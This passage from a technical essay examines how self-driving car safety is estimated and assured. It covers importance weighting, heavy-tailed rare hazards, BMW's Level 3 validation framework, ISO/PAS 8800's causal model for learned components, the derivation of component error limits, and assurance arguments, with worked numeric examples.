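If the company knows how its sample differs from real use, it can correct the estimate by importance weighting, which weights each observation by its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. Suppose customers do 20% of their driving at night, but the test fleet did 80% of its 10,000 hours at night. Each night-time observation then has a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each daytime observation 0.8/0.2, or 4. If four of the twelve types seen once appeared at night and eight by day, their weighted total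 is 4 × 0.25 + 8 × 4 = 33. The company should then expect an unfamiliar condition every 300 hours rather than every 830.

Weighting works only if every real situation has some chance of appearing in the test. A fleet that never drives in snow has no snowy observations to weight. Large weights also make the result unstable, since one more daytime type seen once would add 4 to the total, as much as sixteen night-time types. The company also has to know both probabilities, which is reasonable for night and day but not for an optimiser that chooses each scenario according to the last result. Expert brainstorming has no probabilities to use. Optimisers and brainstorming remain the best way to find things to fix, but a separate sample is needed to estimate what is left.

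### Rare causes, incomplete specifications and new software

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough unknown hazardous scenarios may be unaffordable if their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that many different causes each occur very rarely. To see the effect, compare two cars that fail equally often:

| | Ten causes | Ten thousand causes |
|---|---|---|
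| Each cause occurs | Every 10,000 hours | Every 10 million hours |
| The car fails | Every 1,000 hours | Every 1,000 hours |
| Failures expected in 15,000 hours | 15 | 15 |
| Different causes found | About 8 | 15 |
| Share of future failures prevented by fixing them all | 78% | 0.15% |
| Typical Good–Turing estimate of unseen causes | About 22% | Nearly 100% |

The engineers of the second car find more causes and fix them all, but the car is hardly any safer. Both estimates in this section would reveal the problem. The Good–Turing estimate would show it directly, and the zero-event rule counts failures whatever their cause, so the car would fail that test both before and after the repairs. The engineers need a general measure, such as a second type of sensor or slower driving when the software's confidence is low, which can prevent thousands of rare failures without anyone listing them.

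Koopman and Widen argue that ISO 21448 assumes developers can write specifications complete enough to remove unreasonable risk before release, and that a heavy tail of rare scenarios may make this impossible. They prefer the approach of UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, under which a developer may expect the risk to be acceptable at release while admitting that this expectation is quite uncertain. The developer then has to track safety indicators in service and keep improving the car.

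ISO 21448 also has a clause on monitoring after release, so the two standards differ less in what developers do than in what they may claim at release. Koopman and Widen are probably right about those claims. A test that barely meets a validation target leaves real uncertainty, and stating that uncertainty would be more honest than treating the question as settled.

Their objection also affects what testers count. If the specification does not mention stopped school buses, a tester may not record driving around one as hazardous, and the car can complete 15,000 hours without an "event". Some harms may not fit the criterion. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, none of which definitively injured anyone. Koopman and Widen also imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. It would meet a criterion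 based on total deaths, though the condition about specific road users might rule it out.

The 15,000 hours of test driving apply only to the software version tested, and an update may introduce new weaknesses, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. A hundred test cars driving eight hours a day could repeat the test in 19 days, but repeating 275 million miles for every release is not feasible.

Werling and colleagues reduce the work by recording raw sensor data from their experiments, along with the true positions of objects, and running each new version of the software on the recordings. This suits detectors, since the new version receives the same images as the old one, but it suits planning software less well, because a new planner might have braked earlier, which would have changed the later sensor data. Developers who use the same recordings too often may also overfit the software to them,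 so Werling and colleagues advise keeping the validation data away from the development team.

### BMW's statistical framework

Werling and colleagues describe the framework BMW used to develop and win approval for its first Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They argue that existing standards alone are not enough to validate such a system. In their view, ISO 21448 suggests breaking a limit for the whole vehicle into limits for its components but is vague about how to do so, and testing only the finished car would take a large fleet many years.

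Werling and colleagues test each component and calculate the risk of the whole system from the results. In a simplified example, a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Adding one to the misses and two to the encounters gives estimated failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, so even a sensor with no misses has some estimated chance of failure. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the complete car to the same level would take about 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as many.

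Nearly all of that saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is invisible to both radar and lidar for the same reason. This adds 10⁻⁴ to the chance of failure, nine times the calculated total, yet there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 encounters would include no such pedestrian. To address this, Werling and colleagues use different types of sensor and separate training data, and they model any shared causes they can identify. But they acknowledge that such dependencies are hard to estimate because failures are rare and provide little data.

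A longer example concerns a stopped car that partly blocks the lane. The numbers are invented for illustration:

1. Fleet data show that this happens once every 50 hours. If the system never reacted and one collision in ten were fatal, it would cause 2 × 10⁻³ fatal accidents per hour. To stay within a limit of 10⁻⁹, the system may fail only once in 2 million encounters.
2. Experts list what might affect how soon each sensor detects the car, and the team tests these factors on a track. Varying one factor at a time in 100 experiments reveals two influences. Testing all combinations of high and low values takes 96 experiments and reveals a third, the angle of the stopped car, which also interacts with speed.
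3. The team combines the results in a Bayesian network, along with data on traffic, braking and injuries.
4. A computer draws 100,000 random cases from the network. Someone suffers a severe or fatal injury in 5.6 out of 100,000 encounters on average, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. The limit for all scenarios together is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the design fails.
5. The team looks for the main source of risk, which is the car's own speed. Such obstructions tend to occur when the next lane is congested, so the engineers limit how much faster than that lane the car may drive.

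Unlike the Annex C formula, this method allows the factors to depend on one another. High speed, for example, shortens the distance at which the sensors detect the car and also lengthens the braking distance. The simulation's margin of error covers only the error from random sampling. If the network leaves out an important influence, the estimate will be wrong, and more draws will narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

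The framework deals with undiscovered conditions in two ways. First, it defines hazard scenarios by what could happen to the car, whatever the cause. A collision with the stopped vehicle is the same scenario whether glare or dirt hid the vehicle, so there are far fewer scenarios to discover. Second, it keeps unexplained variation in the model as random noise. In one example, the named influences explain only about half of the variation in detection distance, and the rest still counts towards the risk. An unknown trigger can therefore contribute to the risk estimate, provided that it occurred during the tests.

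A hazard scenario that nobody identified adds nothing to the estimated risk. Werling and colleagues say they know of no method that can be said to find all such scenarios, and they rely on field monitoring for the rest. In their example, a team reviews every emergency stop in the customer fleet around the clock and can switch the system off on a stretch of road where such stops cluster. They report that Personal Pilot L3 is operating within expected norms, but they publish no figures that would let an outsider compare the predicted risk with the actual risk.

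## How does ISO/PAS 8800 explain the errors of a learned component and set requirements for it?

BMW's calculation needs a failure probability for each component of the car. ISO/PAS 8800 covers components that learned their behaviour from data, for which that probability is hardest to obtain. ISO defines an AI model as something that generates an inference or prediction "without being completely defined by human knowledge" (quoted in *What's Really Different with AI?*, 2025), and an AI system as any item or element that uses at least one such model.

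### Why the older scheme does not fit

A programmer can usually trace a wrong output in ordinary software to the line of code that contains the wrong rule, but a learned pedestrian detector has no such line. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) describes the training data as standing in for a detailed specification, so a gap in the data is also a gap in the requirements.

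A learned detector will also always make some errors. Werling and colleagues give the example of requiring a system to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre. No current perception system does this every time, so intensive testing will always reveal violations. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 are supposed to resolve every error they identify, which they could never finish doing for this requirement.

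The condition that causes an error may also be impossible to put into words. A detector can miss an object because of its surroundings, noise, or the general look of the scene. To prove the cause, engineers would need a second image that differed only in that condition, and they often can't make one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that identifying triggering conditions may be neither feasible nor necessary for assuring safety. They prefer to group driving by conditions people can name, such as road type and weather, and measure the error rate in each group.

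This works for estimating risk, but the estimate may not hold in a new place. Suppose a detector misses people who stand in front of striped shutters. The measured rate for "city, daylight, dry" then depends on how many shutters the test cars passed. If the company moves to a city with more of them, the rate rises although no named condition has changed. Engineers who knew the cause could have predicted the rise, so the cause is still worth looking for, even if it isn't needed to calculate the rate.

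### From a wrong output back to its cause

Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 has three parts: a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. According to ISO, the causal model is meant to explain where an AI system's functional insufficiencies come from, and engineers use it to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk.

UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a blog post from a certification company, gives an example of the chain. The specification of the training data is incomplete, so the data lack one class of animal. When an animal of that class walks onto the road, the model misses or misclassifies it, and the car may hit it. ISO 21448 already covers the later steps. ISO/PAS 8800 adds the first, requiring engineers to find out how the weakness got into the model.

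Burton's causal model, which also builds on ISO 21448, has more detail:

1. The training data or the model's architecture has a limitation. For example, developers know too little about the situations the car will encounter, or those situations differ from the training data.
2. The limitation leaves an insufficiency in the trained model.
3. An input with the right triggering condition exposes the insufficiency, and the model gives a wrong output.
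4. Post-processing fails to compensate. This step might include a plausibility check, a redundant calculation, or a filter that discards outputs when the input looks unfamiliar.
5. The system acts unsafely.

Developers can intervene before release by removing causes and measuring what remains, or during operation by catching errors at the fourth step. Burton also includes exacerbating factors that weaken these measures. For instance, developers can't easily correct a bias against wheelchair users if images of them are scarce.

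Tracing the cause matters because one symptom can need very different remedies. A detector might miss a deer for any of these reasons (the rows are illustrations, not ISO's own classes):

| Why the detector missed the deer | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Nobody specified deer, so the training data contain none | Extend the specification and collect images |
| Annotators left the deer in the images unlabelled | Correct the labels |
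| The network shrinks each image until distant deer disappear | Change the architecture |
| A memory fault has altered the network's numbers | Protect the hardware |

The last row describes a hardware fault of the kind ISO 26262 covers, but ISO also includes it in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. From outside the detector, it can look just like the other three.

Not every wrong output affects safety. For example, failing to detect a deer does no harm if the deer is behind a fence. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) treats a missed car as hazardous only if the car was inside a marked region ahead of the vehicle. Burton's criterion is whether post-processing compensates for the error well enough to prevent an unsafe action.

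### From a wrong output forward to a crash

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) adds hazardous error sequences to ISO's model to determine how long an error can last before it becomes dangerous, which neither a marked region nor a plausibility check can do.

They derive the limits by working backwards from the vehicle. In their example, a car travelling at 54 km/h approaches a stationary car 117.5 metres ahead:

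1. With gentle braking at 1 m/s², the car takes 15 seconds to stop, five metres short of the obstacle. Its hardest braking is 8 m/s².
2. They interrupt the braking and calculate how long the interruptions can last in total before even the hardest braking comes too late. The worst case is a single interruption during which the car speeds up again. The answer is 1.97 seconds.
3. The software works in steps of a tenth of a second, so the approach has 150 steps. If braking is missing in fewer than 19 of them, these interruptions cannot cause a collision.
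4. The planner stops braking whenever the tracker, which remembers objects from frame to frame, reports an empty road. The tracker therefore has the same limit.
5. The tracker keeps an object "alive" through short gaps, so it can hide some of the detector's misses but never adds any. Fewer than 19 misses by the detector are therefore safe too.

The same calculation shows how bad the crash could be:

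| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Expected injury |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 19 km/h | None |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 28 km/h | Light or moderate |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 37 km/h | Severe, survival probable |
| Over 3.57 s | 54 km/h | Life-threatening, survival uncertain |

Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on a complete driving system in a detailed simulator. Their model, adjusted to that system, predicted that the car could go 16 consecutive frames without detecting the obstacle and still be safe. They then deleted the detections and ran each case 100 times. The crash rate rose abruptly, from zero with 23 missed frames to 17% with 24 and 100% with 27. The prediction was conservative, mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could while the obstacle was undetected.

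STEAM and the causal model of ISO/PAS 8800 complement each other. STEAM can set a limit on how many deer a detector may miss, and the causal model helps an engineer find out why it misses them and how to meet that limit. Czarnecki and Kuwajima likewise see ISO/PAS 8800 as guidance on making an AI component meet the limits that their method produces.

The backward reasoning works for the planner and the tracker because they follow rules that people wrote, but it doesn't extend to the detector, which is a neural network. Nobody can calculate which images would make the detector miss a car 19 times, so engineers have to test it to estimate how often such patterns of misses occur.

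### How Clause 9 derives requirements

The team that builds an AI component starts with safety requirements that somebody else has set. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list what ISO recommends as inputs to the derivation:

- functional requirements;
- safety requirements allocated to the AI system;
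- definitions of the input space, meaning the range of inputs the component must handle;
- safety-related properties, such as robustness;
- safety analyses of the AI system;
- insufficiencies that came to light in operation.

For supervised learning (training on labelled examples), Clause 9 then covers refining the input space, limiting how often output insufficiencies occur, and choosing metrics and thresholds.

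Refinement makes a vague requirement testable. Burton's example is "detect a pedestrian in the road". Developers need to decide what characterises a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the detector must find one, and how many consecutive errors the rest of the system can absorb. Burton writes the result as a contract. Whenever an input meets the assumptions A, the output must satisfy the guarantee G. No learned component does this for every input, so the contract becomes a probability:

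P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ acceptance criterion

The guarantee can cover accuracy, robustness to small changes in the input, or the reliability of the model's confidence scores. For example, of all the objects that a detector reports with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be real. The guarantee can also limit how errors are distributed, for instance by setting a maximum number of misses in a row.

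In practice, engineers use as a proxy the share of test inputs on which the guarantee fails. Burton warns that this works only if the test inputs reflect real driving.

Problems found in a component can also lead to changes in the larger system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, describes repeated feedback between the AI system and the larger system's safety concept. ISO makes such feedback compulsory in one case. If a component meets its requirements only in part of the input space, its developers must identify this and report it to whoever develops the larger system, according to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026). For example, if a detector fails in heavy rain, the vehicle team might add a radar, reduce speed or exclude heavy rain from the operational design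 domain.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm derive a full set of requirements for a module that decides whether hands-off driving is available. The hazard is that the car mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it and offers the function there. Because the driver remains responsible, this hazard gets the lowest ISO 26262 rating, which requires no special safety measures. They still find a risk of severe injury in their SOTIF analysis, so they apply ISO/PAS 8800.

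The analysis begins with a single requirement, to confirm the car's location with diverse sensors, and ends with nine. The module must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Its accuracy must not differ by more than two percentage points between urban, suburban and rural roads. It must compute a confidence score at least five times a second, and if the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start slowing down within 100 milliseconds.

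They offer the list as a proof of concept, and it shows how easily such numbers can conflict. At five classifications a second, the module makes 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors in that time, but the same requirement also limits false classifications to one. The two limits are consistent only if a long run of wrong answers counts as a single false classification, and the requirement doesn't define this.

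### A worked example for pedestrians

Suppose a vehicle team has turned "do not hit pedestrians" into a requirement that missed detections cause the car to fail to brake in time for a pedestrian at most once in a million hours. If a pedestrian is in the car's path once every ten hours, the detector can fail in at most one of every 100,000 encounters.

The car drives at 36 km/h and its camera takes ten frames a second, so it moves one metre per frame. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 10 metres, and a delay of half a second uses up another five. The detector therefore has to find the pedestrian before she is 15 metres away. Assume for now that one detection is enough to start braking. The number of chances then depends on distance and light:

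| Situation | Pedestrian comes into view at | Consecutive misses that cause failure | Tolerated rate | Miss rate per frame, if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road, daylight | 45 m | 30 | 1 in 100,000 encounters | 68% |
| Open road, dipped headlights | 35 m | 20 | 1 in 100,000 encounters | 56% |
| From behind a parked car, daylight | 20 m | 5 | 1 in 100,000 encounters | 10% |
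| From behind a parked car, night | 20 m | 5 | 1 in 100,000 encounters | 10% |

The last column seems very lenient, since it would let the detector miss the pedestrian in two out of three frames on an open road. The figure is correct only if misses in different frames are independent. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so whatever hides the pedestrian in one will probably hide her in the next.

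This is also why average accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose two detectors each find the pedestrian in 99% of frames when tested on 100,000 people who step out from behind parked cars. At five frames per person, each detector misses the pedestrian in 5,000 of 500,000 frames. If the first detector's misses are scattered at random, the chance that it misses a given person in all five frames is one in ten billion, and it will almost certainly pass. The second detector misses 1,000 people in all five frames and never misses anyone else, so it fails a thousand times as often as the limit allows.

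An average failure rate can also hide a condition in which the detector fails too often. Suppose 80% of encounters happen by day, when the detector fails once in 200,000, and 20% at night, when it fails once in 40,000. The overall rate is one in 111,000, which meets the limit, but the rate at night is two and a half times the limit. If the company later used the car for night deliveries, the vehicle would exceed its own limit even though the software hadn't changed. The limit should therefore apply to each row of the table separately.

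Requirements have to limit false alarms as well as misses, because a detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame would never miss one. For this reason, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an experimental pedestrian emergency brake, splits the system's safety requirement in two. The component has to identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away, and it has to reject inputs that don't resemble its training data, to prevent unnecessary braking.

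Relaxing the limit on false detections tightens the limit on misses. If one detection is enough to brake, and the car may brake without reason once in 5,000 hours, the detector may falsely report a pedestrian only once in 180 million frames. Designers can relax this limit by requiring detections in several frames before the car brakes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) works through the arithmetic for a learned sign detector. If the software needs x detections in n frames, n − x + 1 misses are enough to make it fail. For example, if it needs three detections in five frames, three misses are enough. For the person behind the parked car, the tolerated miss rate then falls from 10% to about 1% of frames, even if misses are independent.

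Real systems have similar margins. In the perception safety case of *The missing link* (2021), a car drives at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames a second, and its tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses. For the same set-up, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* calculates that five further misses lead to a crash with a stopped car, so the whole margin is 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds.

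### A target met in one condition may fail in another

Patel and Jung tested whether a performance target met in one condition is still met in another. They trained groups of neural networks to detect cars in lidar data from KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of recorded drives. The software can reject a detection when the outputs of the networks in a group differ or their confidence scores for the object are low. The target limited the average share of false detections among those the software accepted. Patel and Jung chose a rejection threshold in one condition, such as near distance or clear weather, and applied it unchanged in another.

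When every frame was treated as independent, some thresholds no longer kept the error share within the limit after the move from near to far and from clear weather to rain. In rain, a common summary score of how well the uncertainty values separate correct detections from wrong ones did not fall despite this problem.

Some thresholds did meet the limit in the new condition, but only by rejecting most of the correct detections. A frame in which the software accepts no detections counts as having no errors, so a detector that reports almost nothing can score very well. Patel and Jung therefore report how many correct detections remain whenever a threshold meets a target.

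Their evidence of failure is weaker than it looks because frames from the same drive are not independent. When they counted whole recorded sequences instead, no transfer clearly failed, but neither collection was large enough to show that any target limit was met. Developers who want to claim that a target holds in rain will need many separate drives in rain, not just many frames from a few drives.

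### What ISO leaves to others

The numbers in the pedestrian example do not come from ISO/PAS 8800, which leaves out hazard analysis, rules for particular AI methods and detailed requirements. A universal threshold, such as 99.9% accuracy for every detector, would make little sense because, as the example shows, the tolerable miss rate changes with speed, brakes, frame rate and tracker design. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* criticises the standard for leaving a methodological gap, because developers learn what they must achieve but not how to verify or quantify it.

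Werling and colleagues raise the more serious objection that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already used the two older standards to break the vehicle's risk limit down into error rates for the AI component. They find ISO 21448 vague on this step. The vagueness matters less at lower levels of automation, because a driver can correct most mistakes and engineers can test the remaining requirement on the whole car. They mention one failure to keep the lane per 1,000 hours as a rate that road tests could demonstrate. At Level 3 and above, the safety argument has to rely on this breakdown.

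The pedestrian example has the same weakness. It starts from two figures, one failure in a million hours and one encounter in ten, and calculates the rest from them. Those figures are hard to set because they require a decision about how much of the car's total risk to allocate to missed pedestrians and good data on how often people step into the road.

One reply is that this division of labour is sensible, because an engine controller, a battery monitor and a pedestrian detector have little in common at vehicle level, and one document could hardly contain a hazard analysis for each. ISO also refers to ISO/TS 5083, a separate document on automated driving systems, which has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. And because unmet requirements must be reported, the vehicle team has a chance to correct a bad allocation.

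The missing step, breaking the system's risk down into component targets, can be done. Czarnecki and Kuwajima do it for braking behind a stopped car. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* does it for a sign detector, starting from the system's safety assessment. BMW did it with redundant sensors and simulation for a product that reached customers. These examples don't answer the complaint that the standards fail to explain how to do it. A company could follow all three documents and still choose its component targets badly, and nothing in the documents would reveal the mistake.

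The published derivations also depend on having separate components. Czarnecki and Kuwajima can set a limit for the detector because a tracker and a planner with known rules come after it. If a single network turned camera images directly into steering and braking, engineers would have no list of detected pedestrians to check for misses and would have to test the behaviour of the whole car instead.

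## What evidence does ISO/PAS 8800 ask for, and is it enough?

A limit of one missed pedestrian in 100,000 encounters is useful only if developers can show that their detector meets it. ISO organises this work as an AI safety lifecycle, which Abbaspour and colleagues summarise in their paper on hands-off driving. Developers first build an assurance argument and derive safety requirements. They then collect data, train the model, test it and monitor it in customers' cars, returning to earlier steps whenever they find a problem. Ordinary software inside the AI system, such as a filter that brightens the camera image, still falls under ISO 26262, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*.

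A triggering condition can come to light at four stages of this lifecycle. For a pedestrian detector and low sun, it might happen like this:

| Clause | How low sun comes to light | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| 11: data | Few training images have the sun near the horizon | Add a data requirement and collect more images |
| 12: tests | The detector misses more people when the sun is low | Pass the failures on for analysis |
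| 13: safety analysis | Failures that looked unrelated all involve glare | Find the cause and choose a remedy |
| 14: operation | Drivers often brake hard on west-facing roads in the evening | Restrict the function, retrain, and get the new version approved |

### Safety analysis of the dataset

Under Clause 11, a dataset has its own lifecycle, with requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, another paper from Qualcomm, take nine safety properties of datasets from ISO/PAS 8800. In simplified form:

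- accuracy: the labels are right;
- completeness: the data cover the whole input space, including dangerous situations;
- correctness: the data match the real things they are supposed to record;
- independence: no information leaks from the training data into the test data;
- integrity: processing has not corrupted the data;
- representativeness: the mix of situations matches the operational design domain;
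- temporality: the data are not out of date;
- traceability: engineers can reconstruct where the data came from and how they used them;
- verifiability: someone can check the other properties objectively.

To look for gaps, engineers can use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), applying guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each requirement. Suppose the requirement is for pictures of pedestrians in daylight. For "no", engineers would ask whether the data lacks any pictures of people against the sun. For "less", they would ask whether such scenes are rarer in the data than on real roads, and for "wrong", whether annotators overlooked people in the glare. The last problem is the hardest to notice, because a test would then count the detector's miss as a correct answer.

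Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate dataset checks with a requirement for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails, so the check is useful for catching images that were never annotated. But 10,000 annotated images all taken at noon would pass. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the design domain, but the paper has no calculation to support the number. Another requirement allows annotated pedestrians to be up to 70% hidden, so a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would meet it.

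Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a triggering condition in which the software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Engineers suspect the problem from experience, gather real examples, create more in a simulator and add them to the test data. Abbaspour and colleagues say this provides objective evidence that the system meets its requirements in extreme conditions. But they don't test a detector, and a test with added shadows is evidence of safety only if a detector passes it.

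They also rate the published documentation of well-known datasets. For KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, they find explicit evidence of integrity, correctness, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. They find no evidence of independence for nuScenes or Waymo. A lack of independence can inflate test results. They cite a study of nuScenes and another dataset, Argoverse 2, in both of which the training and test drives often covered the same places. When the researchers separated the locations, the measured performance of map-building software dropped significantly. These datasets were built for research rather than for a safety argument, so a car maker's own data may be better documented.

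### Tests, failures and their causes

Clause 12 covers verification, which checks that the AI system meets its own safety requirements, and validation, which checks that those requirements achieve their purpose once the system is part of the car. A detector could pass verification on clean images but fail validation because a dirty windscreen scatters the sunlight.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* lists several kinds of test, which would differ in how well they reveal low sun:

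- Statistical tests measure error rates, but would reveal the problem only if engineers sort the results by the position of the sun.
- Experts can write a low-sun test if they already suspect the problem.
- Robustness tests add noise or other disturbances to the input, and could include artificial glare.
- Gradient-based searches use the network's internal calculations to find inputs that make it fail. They may find odd patterns of pixels instead of anything a driver would recognise.
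- Explainability techniques show what influenced an output, and might reveal that a bright patch of sky outweighed the pedestrian.

Developers can supplement physical tests with simulated ones, but then they have to validate the whole process that generates the simulated data and compare its results with real data.

Engineers examine test failures in the safety analysis of Clause 13. They assess how dangerous each failure is, look for its root cause in the requirements, the dataset or the model's design, and choose measures to prevent, detect or control the error. If a detector fails in low sun, for example, they could retrain it, add software that recognises glare, or make the car slow down.

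As with the missed deer, the remedy depends on the cause. If the sun turns the part of the image showing the pedestrian completely white, more training won't help the model detect her, because the image no longer contains her. The car needs a better camera or another sensor.

### Monitoring and re-approval

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers operation. According to Abbaspour and colleagues' hands-off paper, developers need a way to respond to unacceptable risks in the field, and any modified AI system needs a new approval before it goes back into use. The document also has subclauses on collecting field data, evaluating risk, retraining, and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument.

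Missed pedestrians are hard to monitor because a car cannot report someone it never detected. Developers must rely on indirect signs, such as a driver braking suddenly or a radar detecting something the camera does not. They can also use software that flags unfamiliar inputs, though it may miss glare that resembles the training images. To measure how often the detector fails, developers also need people to label a sample of the recordings.

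### The assurance argument

Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) say in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that compiling the evidence from each stage of development is no longer enough to release an automated vehicle. Manufacturers also need an argument that explains how each piece of evidence helps show that the risk is acceptable. The team, which includes engineers from the truck maker MAN and the assessor TÜV SÜD, finds support for this view in ISO/PAS 8800.

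Engineers often draw such an argument as a tree, in which the top claim splits into smaller claims and each branch ends in evidence. Clause 8 covers assurance arguments in general, and Annex B has an example pattern for supervised learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) has a similar pattern that is freely available, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies it to an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians. The top claim in that paper is that the pedestrian-recognition component meets the safety requirements allocated to it within its operational design domain. Descriptions of the system, the domain and the component provide the context for the claim. If a company changes the domain, for example by adding winter evenings, it has to check whether the old evidence still supports the claim.

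The AMLAS pattern separates the claim that the model satisfies its machine-learning requirements from the claim that these requirements are a valid development of what the larger system needs. A detector could satisfy every written requirement and still be dangerous because none of them covered low sun.

Evidence can concern the product, such as a detector's miss rate in low sun, or the process, such as a record of how the company trains its annotators. Loba and colleagues also find this distinction in ISO/PAS 8800. Good annotators make the labels more trustworthy, but they do not make up for missing images.

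Each step in the argument can also be wrong. Engineers therefore mark important steps with assurance claim points, where a separate argument explains why anyone should have confidence in that step. Annex B has examples for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. A branch for low sun could look like this, with invented numbers:

- Claim: in low sun, the system fails to recognise a pedestrian in at most one of every 100,000 encounters.
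  - Context: city streets, with the sun ahead of the car and less than 15 degrees above the horizon.
  - Inference: the system fails only if the camera and the radar both miss the pedestrian.
  - Assumption: their failures are independent.
  - Claim: the camera detector misses at most one pedestrian in 100.
    - Evidence: 370 staged encounters without a miss.
  - Claim: the radar misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000.
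    - Evidence: 3,700 staged encounters without a miss.

By the statistics for zero failures, the tests support both limits together with at least 95% confidence. Testing the whole system directly would take about 300,000 encounters. The saving depends on three claim points:

1. The assumption. Radar does not use visible light, so glare should not affect it. But a person standing close to a parked van might be hard for both sensors to detect, so the engineers need data on how often both fail together.
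2. The inference. It holds only if the car brakes when just one sensor detects a pedestrian. If the designers require both to agree, in order to prevent false alarms, a miss by the camera alone is enough to cause a failure. The evidence then supports a limit of only about one failure in 90 encounters, roughly a thousand times the claimed rate.
3. The evidence. An assessor should check that the tests used the release version of the software, varied the sun's angle and the pedestrian's clothing, and kept these scenes out of the training data. Repeating one scene 370 times is not the same as 370 independent tests.

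None of these problems would be visible in the test results themselves, which contain no misses at all.

### Battery charge: tests without a full argument

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, researchers at RISE Research Institutes of Sweden consider how an independent assessor could examine a neural network that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. They are mainly concerned that if the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

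The RISE team used a network that other researchers had trained. It makes each estimate from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. The computer stores each reading as 64 bits. Using recorded readings, the team fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for an entire discharge and compared the resulting estimates with those from the clean data. They repeated this for 62 of the 64 bits of each input, leaving out the first two because changing them could cause errors in the program itself.

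Faults in the voltage data caused the largest errors in the estimates, followed by faults in current and temperature. The size of the error in the data was a poor predictor of its effect on the estimates. For example, fixing digits at 0 distorted the temperature readings most but affected the estimates least.

Some faults also mattered only at certain charge levels. With one digit of the voltage fixed at 1, significant errors began only when the charge fell below about 44%. The software scales each reading to between 0 and 1, and this digit is already 1 when the scaled voltage is above 0.5. Below that, the digit can be 0, and changing it to 1 turns a reading of 0.4 into 1.6. A test that stopped at half charge would have missed these errors.

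The experiment is good evidence that this network is sensitive to corrupted inputs, but it covers only a small part of what an assessor would need:

- The team measured the size of each error but not its direction, so the results do not separate dangerously low estimates from high ones.
- The training data contain only discharge cycles, although overcharging happens while the battery is charging. The team believes the results also illustrate what would happen then.
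- The network was set up for 25 °C. The team did not test cold or ageing batteries, which would be closer to triggering conditions than a stuck digit is.
- The team proposes a simple monitor without AI that would block dangerous estimates, but leaves testing it to future work. The monitor would rely partly on voltage, so the same faulty sensor could mislead both it and the network.

### Hands-off driving: an argument without tests

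Abbaspour and colleagues' analysis of hands-off driving has the opposite gap. They trace a possible collision to a learning problem in the module that recognises the road, and derive the nine requirements described earlier, but they don't build or test a module. They add requirements because the initial risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, which they assume rather than calculate.

They do explain how a developer could complete the argument. The developer would measure performance against each requirement, estimate the remaining risk, and compare it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk were too high, the developer would tighten the requirements, for example by raising the minimum confidence score from 0.80 to 0.85.

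This would help only if the module's wrong answers have low scores. If it mistakes an ordinary road for a motorway with a score of 0.95, the mistake passes both thresholds. The target is also demanding, since demonstrating it directly with 95% statistical confidence would take about 3 million kilometres without an event.

### Is the evidence enough?

The most obvious complaint about ISO/PAS 8800 is that it sets no thresholds, so two suppliers could both follow it and set limits for similar detectors that differ by a factor of ten. But a single number would suit few applications, as the pedestrian example showed, and it could quickly become outdated as designs change. ISO could more easily standardise the method for deriving a number. Werling and colleagues found that BMW's statistical methods were largely the same for components with and without machine learning, although learned components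 needed extra care against overfitting.

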